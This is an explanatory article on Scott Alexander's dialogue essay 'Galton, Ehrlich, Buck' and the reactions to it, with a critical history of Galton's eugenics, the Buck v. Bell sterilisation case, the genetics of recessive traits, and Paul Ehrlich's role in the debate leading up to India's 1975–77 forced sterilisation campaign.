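# Scott Alexander's "Galton, Ehrlich, Buck" and the comparison with AI-risk advocacy

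## What the essay argues and how readers answered it

*Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* is an essay about eugenics, the attempt to change a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist, published it on his blog Astral Codex Ten on 15 May 2023. The blog has many readers among rationalists, a mostly online community interested in how to reason well, and among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The exact day comes from Scene Wiki's *Francis Galton*, part of an outside index of the blog's archive. That date is consistent with the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023), which released an audio reading on 19 May.

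The essay and its footnotes never mention AI. Readers and other commentators connected the essay with campaigns to restrict AI.

The title names three people. Francis Galton was the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics". Paul Ehrlich is the Stanford biologist whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* recommended forced measures against population growth. Carrie Buck was a young woman whose forced sterilisation the US Supreme Court approved in 1927. The initials also play on *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book alternates its chapters with dialogues, and most of Alexander's essay is a dialogue too.

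The psychologist Adam Mastroianni's review of Galton's autobiography prompted Alexander's essay. Alexander already knew the review because it had appeared in the results of his own book review contest in September 2022, according to Scene Wiki's *Memories Of My Life*. In *How to keep cakes moist and cause the greatest tragedies of the 20th century*, Mastroianni asks why a man so far ahead of his time in statistics and psychology lacked the same foresight about morals. He considers several explanations, including that the people likely to object had no place in the conversation. He ends with some hope that a public debate open to everyone resists bad ideas better than Galton's closed circle did. Alexander mostly sets aside the question of Galton's moral blindness and asks what people should do with Galton's idea now.

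### The argument between Adraste and Beroe

Beroe speaks first and defends voluntary eugenics. She says that Islam inspired Osama bin Laden, yet people rightly condemn his murders without condemning the religion. She asks why they shouldn't likewise condemn forced sterilisation and gas chambers without condemning eugenics that avoids both. When Adraste asks what that would look like, Beroe suggests paying the most talented people to have many children, setting up a sperm bank with gifted donors, and offering free contraception to anyone who wants it.

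Adraste had expected a worse proposal, to pay "genetically inferior" people who agree to sterilisation. She would ban that because desperate people may accept an irreversible harm for money, which is also why governments ban the sale of organs. She opposes Beroe's milder list with a slippery slope argument, that harmless steps tend to lead to harmful ones. Galton, she argues, also asked for something voluntary and scientifically careful, and his listeners agreed but then did something coercive and horrifying. Someone who repeats his request today has no obvious reason to expect better, and Adraste would prefer that people not think about eugenics at all.

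Beroe objects that this gives enormous power to whoever decides which ideas are too close to an atrocity, and asks whether Adraste would ban Islam. Adraste rejects a general rule and weighs the pros and cons case by case. She concludes that banning Islam would violate religious freedom and fail anyway, whereas the taboo on eugenics already exists and keeping it has almost no downside.

But Beroe says nobody can assess the benefits of eugenics while discussing it is taboo. She mentions Garett Jones's hypothesis that IQ explains most differences between rich and poor countries, and Gregory Cochran's that Ashkenazi Jews have a 15-point genetic advantage in IQ. She blames the taboo for the controversy around both. Adraste points out that Beroe offers no evidence for either. Adraste then argues that eugenics isn't worth pursuing if its benefits are small, and that if they are as large as Beroe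 hopes, condoms and sperm banks will soon look too slow and somebody will turn to quicker methods.

Beroe suspects that Adraste's argument works against everything, since any good policy turns bad in the hands of a violent dictator, and that Adraste uses it only on ideas she already dislikes. Adraste replies that the people behind the sterilisations were "smug Western elites" with a moral mission, much like Beroe and herself, rather than terrorists or warlords. She bets that she would oppose any other idea with the same history.

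Here Alexander interrupts in his own voice to say that she would lose. Ehrlich openly recommended coercion (compliance got by force or by threatening to withhold something people need), particularly for India. By Alexander's figures, India then sterilised about eight million people in two years, probably well under half of them willingly. Ehrlich collected prizes for decades afterwards, while University College London took Galton's name off a building in 2020. Alexander concludes that horror at forced sterilisation cannot be what sustains the taboo on eugenics, because society does not care about forced sterilisation when eugenics is not involved. This inference is a little quick, because people who had never heard of the Indian campaign would behave the same way. In the next speech, Beroe attributes the difference to how much publicity each set of crimes received.

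Beroe then argues that if forced sterilisation discredits eugenics, it should discredit environmentalism ten times as much, because ten times as many people suffered it in environmentalism's name. Adraste finds this absurd, since anyone can tell saving whales from demanding that a foreign dictatorship sterilise its population. Beroe replies that anyone can also tell a sperm bank from a mental hospital that sterilises its patients. She has no objection to saving whales, but complains that Adraste allows environmentalists a distinction that she refuses to eugenicists.

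Adraste falls back on the overall record, which she thinks favours environmentalism. Beroe distrusts such tallies because people's prejudices shape them. She notes that Dor Yeshorim, a group that screens Ashkenazi Jews for dangerous mutations so that two carriers do not marry, could count as a eugenic success, while opposition to nuclear power, which she says kept the world burning coal, could count as an environmentalist disaster.

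An example from politics finally persuades Beroe. If someone proposes handing the government to a kindly communist dictator with good ideas, Adraste wants to be able to reply that people have tried this and the dictator turned out not to be kindly, without being told that she might as well fear saving whales. Beroe concedes the point and says that past atrocities cast "deontological shadows". A deontological rule forbids a kind of act even when breaking the rule seems likely to do good. Beroe thinks such rules arose because people tried certain kinds of apparently good acts, found that the results were evil more often than expected, and gave up the whole category. But she argues that the shadow should rarely fall on speech, belief or opinion, because a society that bans those can no longer correct itself.

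Beroe begins by defending a practice but ends by defending only the right to argue for it. Her last paragraph doesn't show that the sperm bank should open, and she says she might forbid someone to save the whales while protecting that person's right to recommend it. She also wants opinions to go without "the least bit of social sanction", which is much more than legal freedom and hard to reconcile with free speech for the people doing the sanctioning. She never says how to tell a real shadow from an imaginary one, though the dictator example hints that the test is whether a proposal takes away the means of stopping whatever comes next, as absolute power does and a whale sanctuary does not.

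### Coria's defence of Ehrlich

The fifth and last footnote introduces a third speaker, Coria, who calls Ehrlich stupid but not evil. She claims that he did nothing wrong "in expectation", that is, judged by what he could have known beforehand. He extended the population trends of his day and predicted catastrophe. Most forecasters did not think the Green Revolution, the jump in crop yields that prevented it, was possible. Coria says that if Ehrlich had been right, mass sterilisation would have been the only way to save the world. She adds that he went about it properly, taking his case to governments, which agreed.

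Beroe protests that this argument could justify anything. Coria readily extends it to Galton's successors, who feared genetic decline and also went through legal channels. She denies defending pure consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to their results. She holds that individuals must follow strict deontological rules, while governments are held to a standard between the two. In a crisis, governments may act for the greater good within their constitutions, and others may then judge them only by whether they made the world better or worse. For example, she says that seizing property violates rights when a neighbour does it but is ordinary public business when a legitimate government does it after due consideration. She also cites lockdowns during the coronavirus pandemic.

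By that standard the sterilisation campaigns were bad, since they caused great suffering for nothing. Coria still won't call Ehrlich's part in them wrong. If you hug a friend and the hug sets off a fatal aneurysm you didn't know about, the result is bad, but you haven't done anything wrong.

The hug is a poor analogy for forced sterilisation, because no one expects a hug to hurt or kill anyone, whereas forced sterilisation injures the person every time it goes as planned. Only its promised benefit is uncertain. Coria's appeal to procedure also has a problem. The licence she gives governments depends on legitimacy, due consideration and constitutional limits, but by Alexander's own account India carried out the campaign under martial law, after amending its constitution, while foreign lenders and donors pressed for more sterilisations.

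Adraste points out that the slippery slope she described is happening in their own conversation. She wanted a taboo, Beroe proposed relaxing it on a promise of no coercion, and within minutes Coria was arguing that coercion is sometimes fine. Coria replies that Adraste is free to lobby against sterilisation as a citizen, but not to declare it off limits for all time. Coria adds that Ehrlich and his opponents are all good people doing what they think is right, and that whichever of them is mistaken has failed intellectually rather than morally.

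### What Alexander signs his name to

Alexander warns that his characters' views are not his, but he agrees with one passage, Beroe's final paragraph. He writes that he "definitely" does not agree with Coria's final paragraph. He admits that the problem bothers him, because he finds it hard to locate a middle ground between her position and pure minarchist libertarianism, in which the state does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. The difficulty is explaining why a government that may override rights to fight an epidemic may not also sterilise people to prevent a famine. The reader who started the thread *ACX: Galton, Ehrlich, Buck* on The Motte, a discussion forum, thought Alexander was right to be uncomfortable and was glad he had included Coria.

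There may be more middle ground than he allows. Adraste pointed to some of it early on when she singled out irreversible acts. Governments can repay a tax or lift a quarantine. A state could keep those powers but renounce permanent interference with people's bodies. That position differs from both Coria's and the libertarian's, though someone would still have to explain why the limit should apply in a real emergency.

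In the section on Ehrlich and in the footnotes, Alexander also rejects as indefensible the argument that eugenics could not work, since breeders change animals and heredity affects human traits. He adds that the historical eugenicists were hopelessly confused about genetics and imagined they could remove complicated conditions as if each came from a single recessive gene. So he thinks selection could work in principle, but that the actual programmes could not have worked.

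In Alexander's post, Coria says that anyone who wants to do better than Ehrlich must be smarter, not more moral. That is nearly the opposite of a call for humility, a lesson that came mostly from Astral Codex Ten's comment section and not from Alexander. One reader there took the post to be about well-meaning people with too much faith in their own intelligence.

### Objections from readers

One commenter thought the dialogue overlooked a simpler safeguard, common-sense morality: if you believe the only way to save the world is something most people would consider a serious human rights violation, you are probably wrong. Others replied that eugenics *was* common sense to many people in the 1930s, and that the rule favours whoever gets to define human rights. The rule would have helped against Ehrlich, who complained in *The Population Bomb* (1968) about Americans who were horrified at making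 population control a condition of food aid. Those Americans were right. But the rule might not have helped against the eugenicists of the 1920s. Mastroianni found hardly any opposition to eugenics for several decades after Galton named it, and the Supreme Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one.

The same reader disliked Adraste's phrase about smug elites, which fits almost any political view that many people have held. The reader suggested that conservatives who want to ban medical treatment for transgender children also think they know better than the families concerned. This is a fair criticism of the phrase but a less fair one of Adraste, whose wager also required a history of mass involuntary sterilisation, which very few movements have.

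Other commenters attacked the comparison between the movements. One argued that coercion was part of eugenics from the start, quoting at length from a 1908 address in which Galton relied on social pressure to encourage the "worthy" but called hindering the "unfit" the more pressing subject. Another said that someone who supports forced sterilisation is a typical eugenicist but an untypical environmentalist. Someone replied that environmentalists are far more numerous, so a small fraction of them could outnumber nearly all the eugenicists. Someone else attributed the difference to labels, arguing that if people started accusing every "environmentalist" of wanting to sterilise the poor, within a few decades only those who did want that would still use the word.

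The objection still has some merit. Eugenics is by definition about who has children, while most of environmentalism is not. The population-control movement is a closer counterpart, and if Beroe had named it instead, Adraste could have gladly put it under the same taboo and kept her money. There is some sign that environmentalists have moved this way themselves. A commenter who described running an environmental organisation and having 25 years in the field reported that American professionals overwhelmingly regard Ehrlich as discredited, some with contempt, and that worry about overpopulation survives mainly as a vague memory among older supporters. Another reader disagreed, seeing a good deal of hostility to having children among young environmentalists, especially in Europe. Both were speaking from personal experience. If the first is right, Alexander's picture of a world in which nobody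 minds what Ehrlich said leaves out environmental professionals, who know the subject best.

One reader also objected to Beroe's promise to keep everything voluntary. Once people accept that eugenics is a good idea in principle, the reader wrote, a few forced sterilisations start to look appealing, and in practice the line between optional and compulsory is blurry. The reader cited Covid vaccination, arguing that Western governments did not physically force anyone but came close by shutting the unvaccinated out of ordinary life. Another, less worried reader answered that society has developed strong "antibodies" against forced sterilisation, and that groups such as the Amish still manage to refuse new technology. The first reader's point about the blurry line supports Adraste's case better than her own example of Galton does, because it describes how voluntary eugenics would become compulsory.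 A government convinced of a policy's value can leave it optional on paper while making it harder and harder to refuse.

### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

David Thorstad, a philosophy professor whose blog criticises effective altruism, is more concerned with Alexander than with this argument. His *Human Biodiversity (Part 4: Astral Codex Ten)* (2024) covers Alexander's long engagement with "human biodiversity" ideas and the people who promote them. The term refers to claims about genetic differences between races, which critics regard as modern race science. Part of Thorstad's evidence is an alleged private email from Alexander, which Thorstad could not authenticate and on which Alexander declined to comment.

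On LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, replies to Thorstad's *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)* were mostly about whether the post was fair. A defender of Alexander said that Thorstad took quotations out of context and paraphrased people uncharitably, turning one woman's wish to provide birth control in Haiti into a plan to sterilise people of colour. The defender also found no clear argument in the post, only a list of racists about whom Alexander had once said something mildly kind. Another commenter thought the post was biased but relatively well sourced, and a third saw no reason to suspect Thorstad of lying.

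One of Alexander's critics took his agreement with Beroe's final paragraph to mean that he thinks claims about race and genetics are worth debating. He probably does, since the principle that atrocities should rarely be a reason to restrict opinion would cover those claims. But this isn't evidence that he believes them, and the hypotheses about IQ come from an earlier speech by Beroe that he did not endorse. The essay has more trouble answering the critic's argument that some white nationalists use discussion of IQ and heredity to recruit, and count on debaters who feel obliged to hear everyone out. In that case speech can itself be a step down the slippery slope, and the self-correction Beroe hopes for depends on the participants wanting to be corrected. The word "rarely" allows for such cases, but Beroe doesn't say how to recognise them.

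## Galton, Carrie Buck and eugenic sterilisation

Both sides of Alexander's dialogue assume that Francis Galton wanted something gentle and that other people made it cruel. Alexander agrees in his own voice, writing in the Astral Codex Ten essay that several hundred thousand forced sterilisations followed from Galton's ideas "without his support or consent". Galton's writings support only part of this account.

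### What Galton wanted

Galton described his programme in a 1901 lecture, which he reprinted in *Essays in Eugenics* (1909). He supposed that "civic worth", a mixture of character, energy, intellect and physical power, varies among people much as height does, with most near the middle and few at either end. He placed about 35 people in 10,000 in the top group of his table. He estimated that couples from that group produced sons of the same quality at 143 times the rate of couples just above the average, so he thought it most efficient to concentrate on them.

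Galton imagined universities awarding diplomas to a few outstanding young men. Fellow students and tutors would vote, and a committee would interview the finalists and look into their family histories. Women could earn diplomas too, with more weight given to a medical examination and their relatives. The winners would get dowries, healthy homes and help in emergencies, while public opinion and something like religious feeling would press them to marry each other early. If the ablest women married at 21 or 22 instead of 28 or 29, and the other incentives worked, he thought each might raise one more son and one more daughter. These diplomas are the "Certificates Of Fitness" that an Astral Codex Ten commenter recalled.

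None of that is compulsory, and in the same lecture Galton called it "far more important" to increase births among the best families than to limit them among the worst. But he also repeated, with evident approval, the view that the country should segregate all habitual criminals and deny them any chance to have children. He thought this would cause "no unwarrantable hardship".

Galton's sense of urgency had changed by October 1908, when he called negative eugenics (discouraging or preventing births among people judged unfit) "unquestionably the more pressing subject" in *Local Associations for Promoting Eugenics*, the address that Alexander's commenter quoted (Galton, 1908). The phrase doesn't prove the commenter's case by itself. Galton immediately set the subject aside, because a Royal Commission on the Feeble-minded had just reported and he expected Parliament to take it up.

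Galton is much clearer in the last chapter of his autobiography, *Memories of My Life* (1908). He denies critics' charge that eugenics would mean compulsory marriages, but then writes that "stern compulsion ought to be exerted" to stop people "seriously afflicted by lunacy, feeble-mindedness, habitual criminality, and pauperism" from having children freely. The method might be seclusion or "other ways yet to be devised", provided a humane and well-informed public could accept it. That condition is weaker than it looks, because Galton thought the public had yet to learn the facts and had no doubt that democracy would eventually withdraw this liberty from the "undesirable classes".

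In a footnote, Alexander says that Galton's unpublished novel about a eugenic utopia has social pressure and sometimes exile but no forced sterilisation, though he warns that he is no expert on Galton. The surviving fragments, which Galton's disciple Karl Pearson printed in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, describe a harsher society than "social pressure" suggests. The trust that runs the colony of Kantsaywhere spends nothing on the "naturally feeble". People who fail its examinations are treated harshly if they have children, but otherwise live pleasantly. Those in the lowest grade must work hard and remain celibate in labour colonies.

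"Without his consent" is right in a narrow sense, because Galton didn't ask for surgery in any of these writings and died in 1911, long before most of the operations. But he did support compulsion. Alexander is also wrong that Galton died before the misuse began. Gould (1985) notes in *Carrie Buck's Daughter* that Indiana passed a eugenic sterilisation law in 1907. The historian Edward Larson writes that the political movement for eugenic statutes arose with Galton's "blessing".

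This removes much of the contrast between a cautious founder and reckless followers. Galton was cautious about evidence and tactics, and in 1909 he advised campaigners to "move discreetly" so as not to provoke a reaction, but he was much less cautious about using force. His record also weakens Adraste's slippery slope argument, because her main example of a voluntary scheme that turned coercive was never wholly voluntary.

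### How Virginia got its law

Lombardo's *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (1985) traces the law behind *Buck v. Bell* to three friends, using their letters and the minutes of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded. Albert Priddy was the Colony's superintendent. Aubrey Strode, a state senator and lawyer, had led the effort to found it. Irving Whitehead, Strode's friend since boyhood, sat on its first board.

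Priddy was sterilising women years before any Virginia law mentioned the operation. In 1916 Strode wrote an amendment that let the Colony give whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" it thought proper, which Priddy and Whitehead read as permission to sterilise. Whitehead recommended the operations on Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie, whom Richmond police had taken from their home while Mallory's husband was working away at a sawmill. By Mallory's account, the doctor who assessed her mental state pointed to a picture of a dog and asked whether it was a dog or a lady. She sued Priddy for $5,000. Priddy claimed medical necessity and the jury found for him, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop sterilising patients until the law changed.

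Priddy then had a sterilisation bill put before legislators, who laughed at it. A budget crisis revived the idea in 1923. The governor and the state hospital board wanted to empty crowded institutions, and sterilised patients could go out to work without having children whom the state might have to support. Strode drafted a new bill, which passed in March 1924 with only two votes against. It applied to inmates of state institutions who were "insane, idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic" and likely to pass the condition on. By August Priddy had eighteen petitions ready, but the Mallory lawsuits had made him wary, so he asked for a test case first.

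### Carrie Buck's commitment and trial

The board chose Carrie Buck, who was eighteen. She had lived since early childhood with foster parents in Charlottesville, Mr and Mrs Dobbs. Buck told Lombardo in a 1982 interview that Mrs Dobbs's nephew had raped her in the summer of 1923. While she was pregnant, the Dobbses petitioned to have her committed. They wrote that her symptoms of feeble-mindedness appeared at ten or eleven, then told the hearing that they had noticed them since her birth, years before she came to live with them. Two doctors and a justice of the peace committed her in January 1924. She gave birth to her daughter Vivian in March and entered the Colony in June.

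On the board's instructions, Carrie's guardian hired a lawyer to challenge the sterilisation order. He chose Whitehead, the former director who had approved Priddy's earlier operations. The Colony had opened a building named after Whitehead that April.

At the trial in November 1924, Strode called witnesses from Carrie's neighbourhood, two Virginia physicians and a eugenics researcher, while Whitehead called nobody. Strode also introduced a deposition from Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, the movement's research and lobbying centre, whose model law had supplied some of the Virginia act's wording. Laughlin had never examined Carrie and got his facts about her from Priddy by post. Even so, his deposition (reprinted in The New Atlantis, 2013) records that she reached the sixth grade in five years of school. The evidence against Vivian was a social worker's remark that the seven-month-old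 seemed "not quite a normal baby". The social worker admitted that knowing about the mother might have prejudiced her.

Whitehead did not call Carrie's teachers, one of whom had written "very good" about her conduct and lessons. On appeal he filed a brief of about eight pages, while Strode's was forty-four. After losing in Virginia's highest court, he appeared with Strode before the Colony's board, and the minutes record that they advised it the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead meant to lose. No document he quotes contains an agreement to lose on purpose, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a lawyer to reassure his client's opponents that their case was going well.

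### Holmes's opinion and the operations

In *Buck v. Bell*, Holmes (1927) wrote for eight of the nine justices. He found that Carrie had received all the procedures the statute required, including notice to the patient, a guardian, a hearing and a right of appeal. He accepted the lower court's findings about her and wrote that, given those findings and the legislature's declarations, the justices could not say that the grounds for sterilising her didn't exist.

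Holmes argued that since a state may call on its best citizens to die for the public welfare, it may ask a lesser sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State". He added that the principle behind compulsory vaccination "is broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", then wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." He answered the objection that the law covered only people in institutions by saying that a state may start with the people it can reach. Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons.

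The vaccination argument, which Coria borrows in Alexander's footnote, came from Laughlin's writings by way of Strode. The comparison is poor, partly because the precedent Holmes cited upheld a smallpox law that punished refusal with a five-dollar fine. A vaccine also protects the person who receives it, and someone who refuses may infect the neighbours. The operation did not protect Carrie from any disease, and it left her permanently infertile because of a prediction about children she hadn't had. Whitehead objected to the comparison only after the decision had caused an outcry, in a petition for rehearing that called the operation "permanent bodily mutilation". The Court denied the petition in October 1927.

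Dr J. H. Bell, who had succeeded Priddy, sterilised Carrie on 19 October 1927. Within a month the board had received a petition to sterilise her sister Doris. According to Gould, Doris was told that her operation was for appendicitis. She had wanted a child more than anything, and learned only in old age why she had never conceived.

The Colony sent Carrie out to work as a domestic servant but could still recall her. Undark's *In the Letters of an 'Imbecile,' the Sham, and Shame, of Eugenics* (2017) quotes her letters asking for a full discharge, including one from December 1928 in which she warned Bell that he might hear of some trouble she had had. When Lombardo met her in old age, she read newspapers daily and helped a friend with crosswords.

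Adraste says that Virginia sterilised Carrie after she made the honour roll at school. In fact, Carrie's daughter Vivian made the honour roll, in April 1931. Gould reports this from Vivian's school records, and DNALC's *Virginia Venable School grade book cover*, part of a genetics education archive, identifies the first-grade book as hers. She was otherwise an average pupil who once had to repeat a term, and she died at eight. The mistake doesn't undermine Adraste's point about incompetence, since Carrie's own school record was good. But Vivian's marks matter because she was the third of Holmes's three generations, and her supposed deficiency made the family's troubles look hereditary.

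### Why the courts and experts failed

Judges in several states, including New Jersey and Indiana, had already ruled against sterilisation statutes, and a Virginia court had freed Willie Mallory's younger daughter Nannie before Priddy could operate on her. Unlike Carrie, the Mallorys had a lawyer who wanted them to win.

Strode had studied the earlier defeats and wrote requirements for hearings and guardians into the Virginia act so that it would survive review. In practice, these requirements protected the law better than the patients. Carrie's guardian, Robert Shelton, went on to represent as many as twenty-five people at a single round of hearings, and accepted less than the statutory fee because the job took so little work. Carrie's experience is a problem for anyone who thinks, as Coria does, that due consideration by a legitimate government makes an act permissible, because officials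 gave her case a great deal of consideration.

The experts didn't provide an independent check either. Priddy wrote to Laughlin with his opinion of Carrie, Laughlin presented it to the trial court as science, the court turned it into a finding, and Holmes treated the finding as settled. Several authorities appeared to agree, but much of their information came from Priddy, who had asked to operate on her. Other experts disagreed about the science. Whitehead's late petition said that competent medical and sociological authorities denied the benefits of sterilisation, but he had called none of them to testify.

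Lombardo thinks an honest defence might have got the whole law struck down. It would at least have given Carrie a good chance of winning. The next patient might have been less lucky, because Holmes's reasoning about sacrifice and vaccination would apply equally to someone who really did have an inherited disability.

### How many people the laws affected

In the ten years after the ruling, twenty states passed sterilisation laws, most of them close copies of Virginia's. Karst (1986), in *Buck v. Bell*, doubted the decision's authority as a precedent, though courts still cited it. Virginia sterilised more than 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972.

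Gould reports about 20,000 forced operations in the United States by January 1935, nearly half of them in California. Lombardo puts the eventual total at about 60,000. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* gives almost 70,000 and notes that North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. The lower end of Alexander's range of 60,000 to 150,000 matches Lombardo's total, but the upper end is more than double the highest of these counts. Official totals probably miss some cases. After the Mallory lawsuits, for example, Priddy recorded "pelvic disease" as the reason for his operations.

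Laughlin's model law was also a basis for the Nazi one. Gould reports some 375,000 sterilisations in Germany by the eve of the Second World War, most of them for "congenital feeblemindedness" and nearly 4,000 for blindness or deafness. Lombardo mentions "millions" but gives no count, so Gould's figure is the better guide. Adraste's figure of about 300,000 German deaths refers to a separate campaign, the murder of disabled and mentally ill people. The American and German sterilisations together come to roughly 440,000, which fits Alexander's "several hundred thousand".

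### The arithmetic of a recessive gene

Even if single recessive genes had caused the traits eugenicists wanted to eliminate, sterilisation would have worked much more slowly than they expected. A recessive condition appears only in people who inherit the gene from both parents. Those who inherit it from one parent are healthy carriers, and no examination available in the 1920s could identify them.

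Suppose a recessive condition affects one person in 10,000, and people choose partners without regard to it. If *q* is the harmful version's share of all copies of the gene, the affected share of the population is *q*², so *q* is 1 in 100. Ten thousand people have 20,000 copies of the gene, of which 200 are harmful. The one affected person has two of those, and 198 healthy carriers have one each.

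Sterilising the affected person therefore removes only 1% of the harmful copies. If the state does this to every affected person in every generation, the harmful share after *n* generations is

*q* / (1 + *nq*)

After one generation, the condition affects 0.98 people in 10,000 instead of 1. Halving the gene's frequency takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg had each published the underlying rule in 1908, so an expert witness in 1924 could have done this calculation for the court.

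Sterilisation reduces common conditions faster than rare ones, but still not as fast as its supporters promised. Laughlin hoped to eliminate the genes of the "most worthless one-tenth" of Americans in two generations. Even on the very generous assumption that a single recessive gene accounted for that tenth, sterilising every affected person for two generations would lower *q* only from about 0.32 to about 0.19, leaving nearly 4% of the population affected.

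The calculation is different for other kinds of inheritance. A dominant gene affects everyone who has a copy, so sterilising people before they had children could remove it quickly. Many traits depend on large numbers of genes, each with a small effect. Alexander's example is schizophrenia, which involves thousands of genes whose harmful variants are also present in healthy people. He writes that the Nazis killed nearly every schizophrenic in Germany and that the condition is as common there today as anywhere else.

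## Paul Ehrlich and forced sterilisation in India

Alexander makes a more serious charge against Ehrlich than against Galton. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he writes that Ehrlich's ideas led to several million forced sterilisations "with his full support and consent". Ehrlich did support compulsory sterilisation in print, but the claim that his ideas led to the sterilisations is much weaker, because the Indian programme and the American pressure behind it both began before his book.

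### What Ehrlich predicted and proposed

Ehrlich was a butterfly specialist at Stanford when the head of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, asked him for a book that might influence the 1968 presidential election. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, he and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* in about three weeks. It came out in May 1968 under his name alone.

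Ehrlich opens *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity is over. He predicts that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs" (quoted in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out*, 1969) and that nothing can prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The famous line that England would not exist in the year 2000 may not come from the book. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) attributes it to the book, but the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* traces it to a promotional visit to Britain, where Ehrlich called that outcome likely.

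Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his "scenarios" as predictions, and the book does tell readers that they are only possibilities. That is a fair defence of the scenarios but not of the first page. He was no more careful on television, telling CBS in 1970 that "the end will come" within fifteen years, by which he meant that the planet would become unable to support humanity.

Ehrlich wanted the Indian government to sterilise every man with three or more children. He wrote that the United States should have offered helicopters, vehicles and surgical instruments, and sent doctors to train people to do vasectomies. He defended the plan by writing, "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause." He also wanted American food aid to depend on population control, and he wanted poor countries to get better terms of trade and "massive economic aid".

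### Why the famine didn't come

Famines killed four to five million people in the 1970s, mostly because of war, according to a count by the economist Stephen Devereux cited in Smithsonian magazine. Ehrlich's "hundreds of millions" was at least forty times too high, even if it means only 200 million. The world death rate did not jump. The share of people who were hungry fell from about one in four when the book appeared to about one in ten half a century later, although the population had more than doubled.

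India's population grew from 548 million in 1971 to 683 million in 1981, and the country didn't run out of food. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* explains that new crop varieties, irrigation and fertiliser let farmers grow three times as much wheat and twice as much rice on the same land. The government guaranteed minimum prices, subsidised fertiliser and lent farmers money. It also bought and stored grain, then sold it cheaply to poor people so that it reached those most likely to starve. Dry regions gained less, and heavy use of groundwater and fertiliser did lasting environmental damage.

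Ehrlich had projected existing trends as if farmers and governments would not respond to them. He also misread what he saw in India. The book describes a taxi ride through a crowded part of Delhi in 1966 that gave him "the feel of overpopulation". Delhi then had about 2.8 million people, compared with about 8 million in Paris. According to Sunita Narain, who heads an environmental think tank in Delhi, most of the city's newcomers were migrants looking for work.

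Coria's defence of Ehrlich depends on whether he could have known better in 1968. India had imported 18,000 tonnes of high-yielding Mexican wheat seed in 1966. In March 1968, two months before the book came out, William Gaud, the head of the US foreign aid agency, gave a speech in which he coined the term "Green Revolution" and pointed to record harvests. India's wheat crop that spring beat its previous record by about a third. An author drafting in a hurry could easily have missed the size of that crop, but the seed imports were public knowledge.

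On the other hand, one good harvest after two years of drought might have been luck. Even Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that it had brought only a temporary reprieve and that population control was still essential. So Ehrlich had good reason to worry in 1968, but not to write that no crash programme could help when one was already under way.

Sterilisation could not have prevented the disaster Ehrlich described, which is a bigger problem for Coria. In a 1969 magazine article, Ehrlich wrote that most of the people who would die in it "have already been born", so sterilising their fathers would not have fed them. It might have made some later famine less severe, but that is a much weaker excuse for forcibly operating on people than an emergency due within the decade.

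Critics also cite Ehrlich's bet with the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 Ehrlich bet that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. He lost, and in 1990 he sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Kovarik points out that the same metals rose in price in the decades before and after, so the bet is poor evidence about scarcity either way. The famine forecast is much better evidence against Ehrlich, since he chose the subject and the date himself.

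### How the Emergency campaign worked

In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral misconduct. Two weeks later she declared the Emergency, which lasted until March 1977. Her government suspended civil liberties, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her younger son Sanjay, who held no government post, made sterilisation his cause.

The health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new population policy in April 1976. *Gender and Power* describes the policy as stopping short of compulsory sterilisation nationwide only because India lacked the doctors and administrators to carry it out. States that thought they could manage it were free to pass their own laws.

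In practice the government rarely needed such a law. It set a target for each state, and officials pressed their subordinates to meet it. Even train conductors and policemen had quotas, according to a passage by the historian Matthew Connelly quoted in Econlib (2008). People who refused the operation could lose their pay, ration cards, irrigation water, electricity, rickshaw licences or medical care. The state of Haryana told its employees that a wife's contraceptive coil did not exempt them, even though the coil would also have prevented births. A survey quoted by Sur (2021), in *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use*, found that health workers also misled doubters by quietly telling them that doctors could reverse the operation later.

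Some officials used the police to force people to be sterilised. At Uttawar, a village in Haryana, about eight hundred people had refused to cooperate. Officials cut off the electricity and invented firearms charges, then sent in armed police, who took 180 villagers away for vasectomies. One had only a daughter and said so. The doctor refused to operate on him until the police insisted. In Muzaffarnagar, after riots against the campaign in October 1976, police seized rickshaw drivers and stallholders for sterilisation. Two days later they rounded up more people, including two men over 75 and two boys under 18.

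The best figures come from the Shah Commission, an inquiry that the next government set up. *Data on Sterilization* (2025), a written answer to parliament from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, reproduces the commission's totals for each state by financial year (April to March).

| | Operations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Operations, 1976–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
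| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

Kerala, in the far south, missed its target, while Delhi carried out almost five times as many sterilisations as the government had asked for. Sur reports an earlier finding that a state's distance from New Delhi accounts for two-thirds of the variation in performance. This fits the usual view that Sanjay Gandhi's personal influence drove the campaign.

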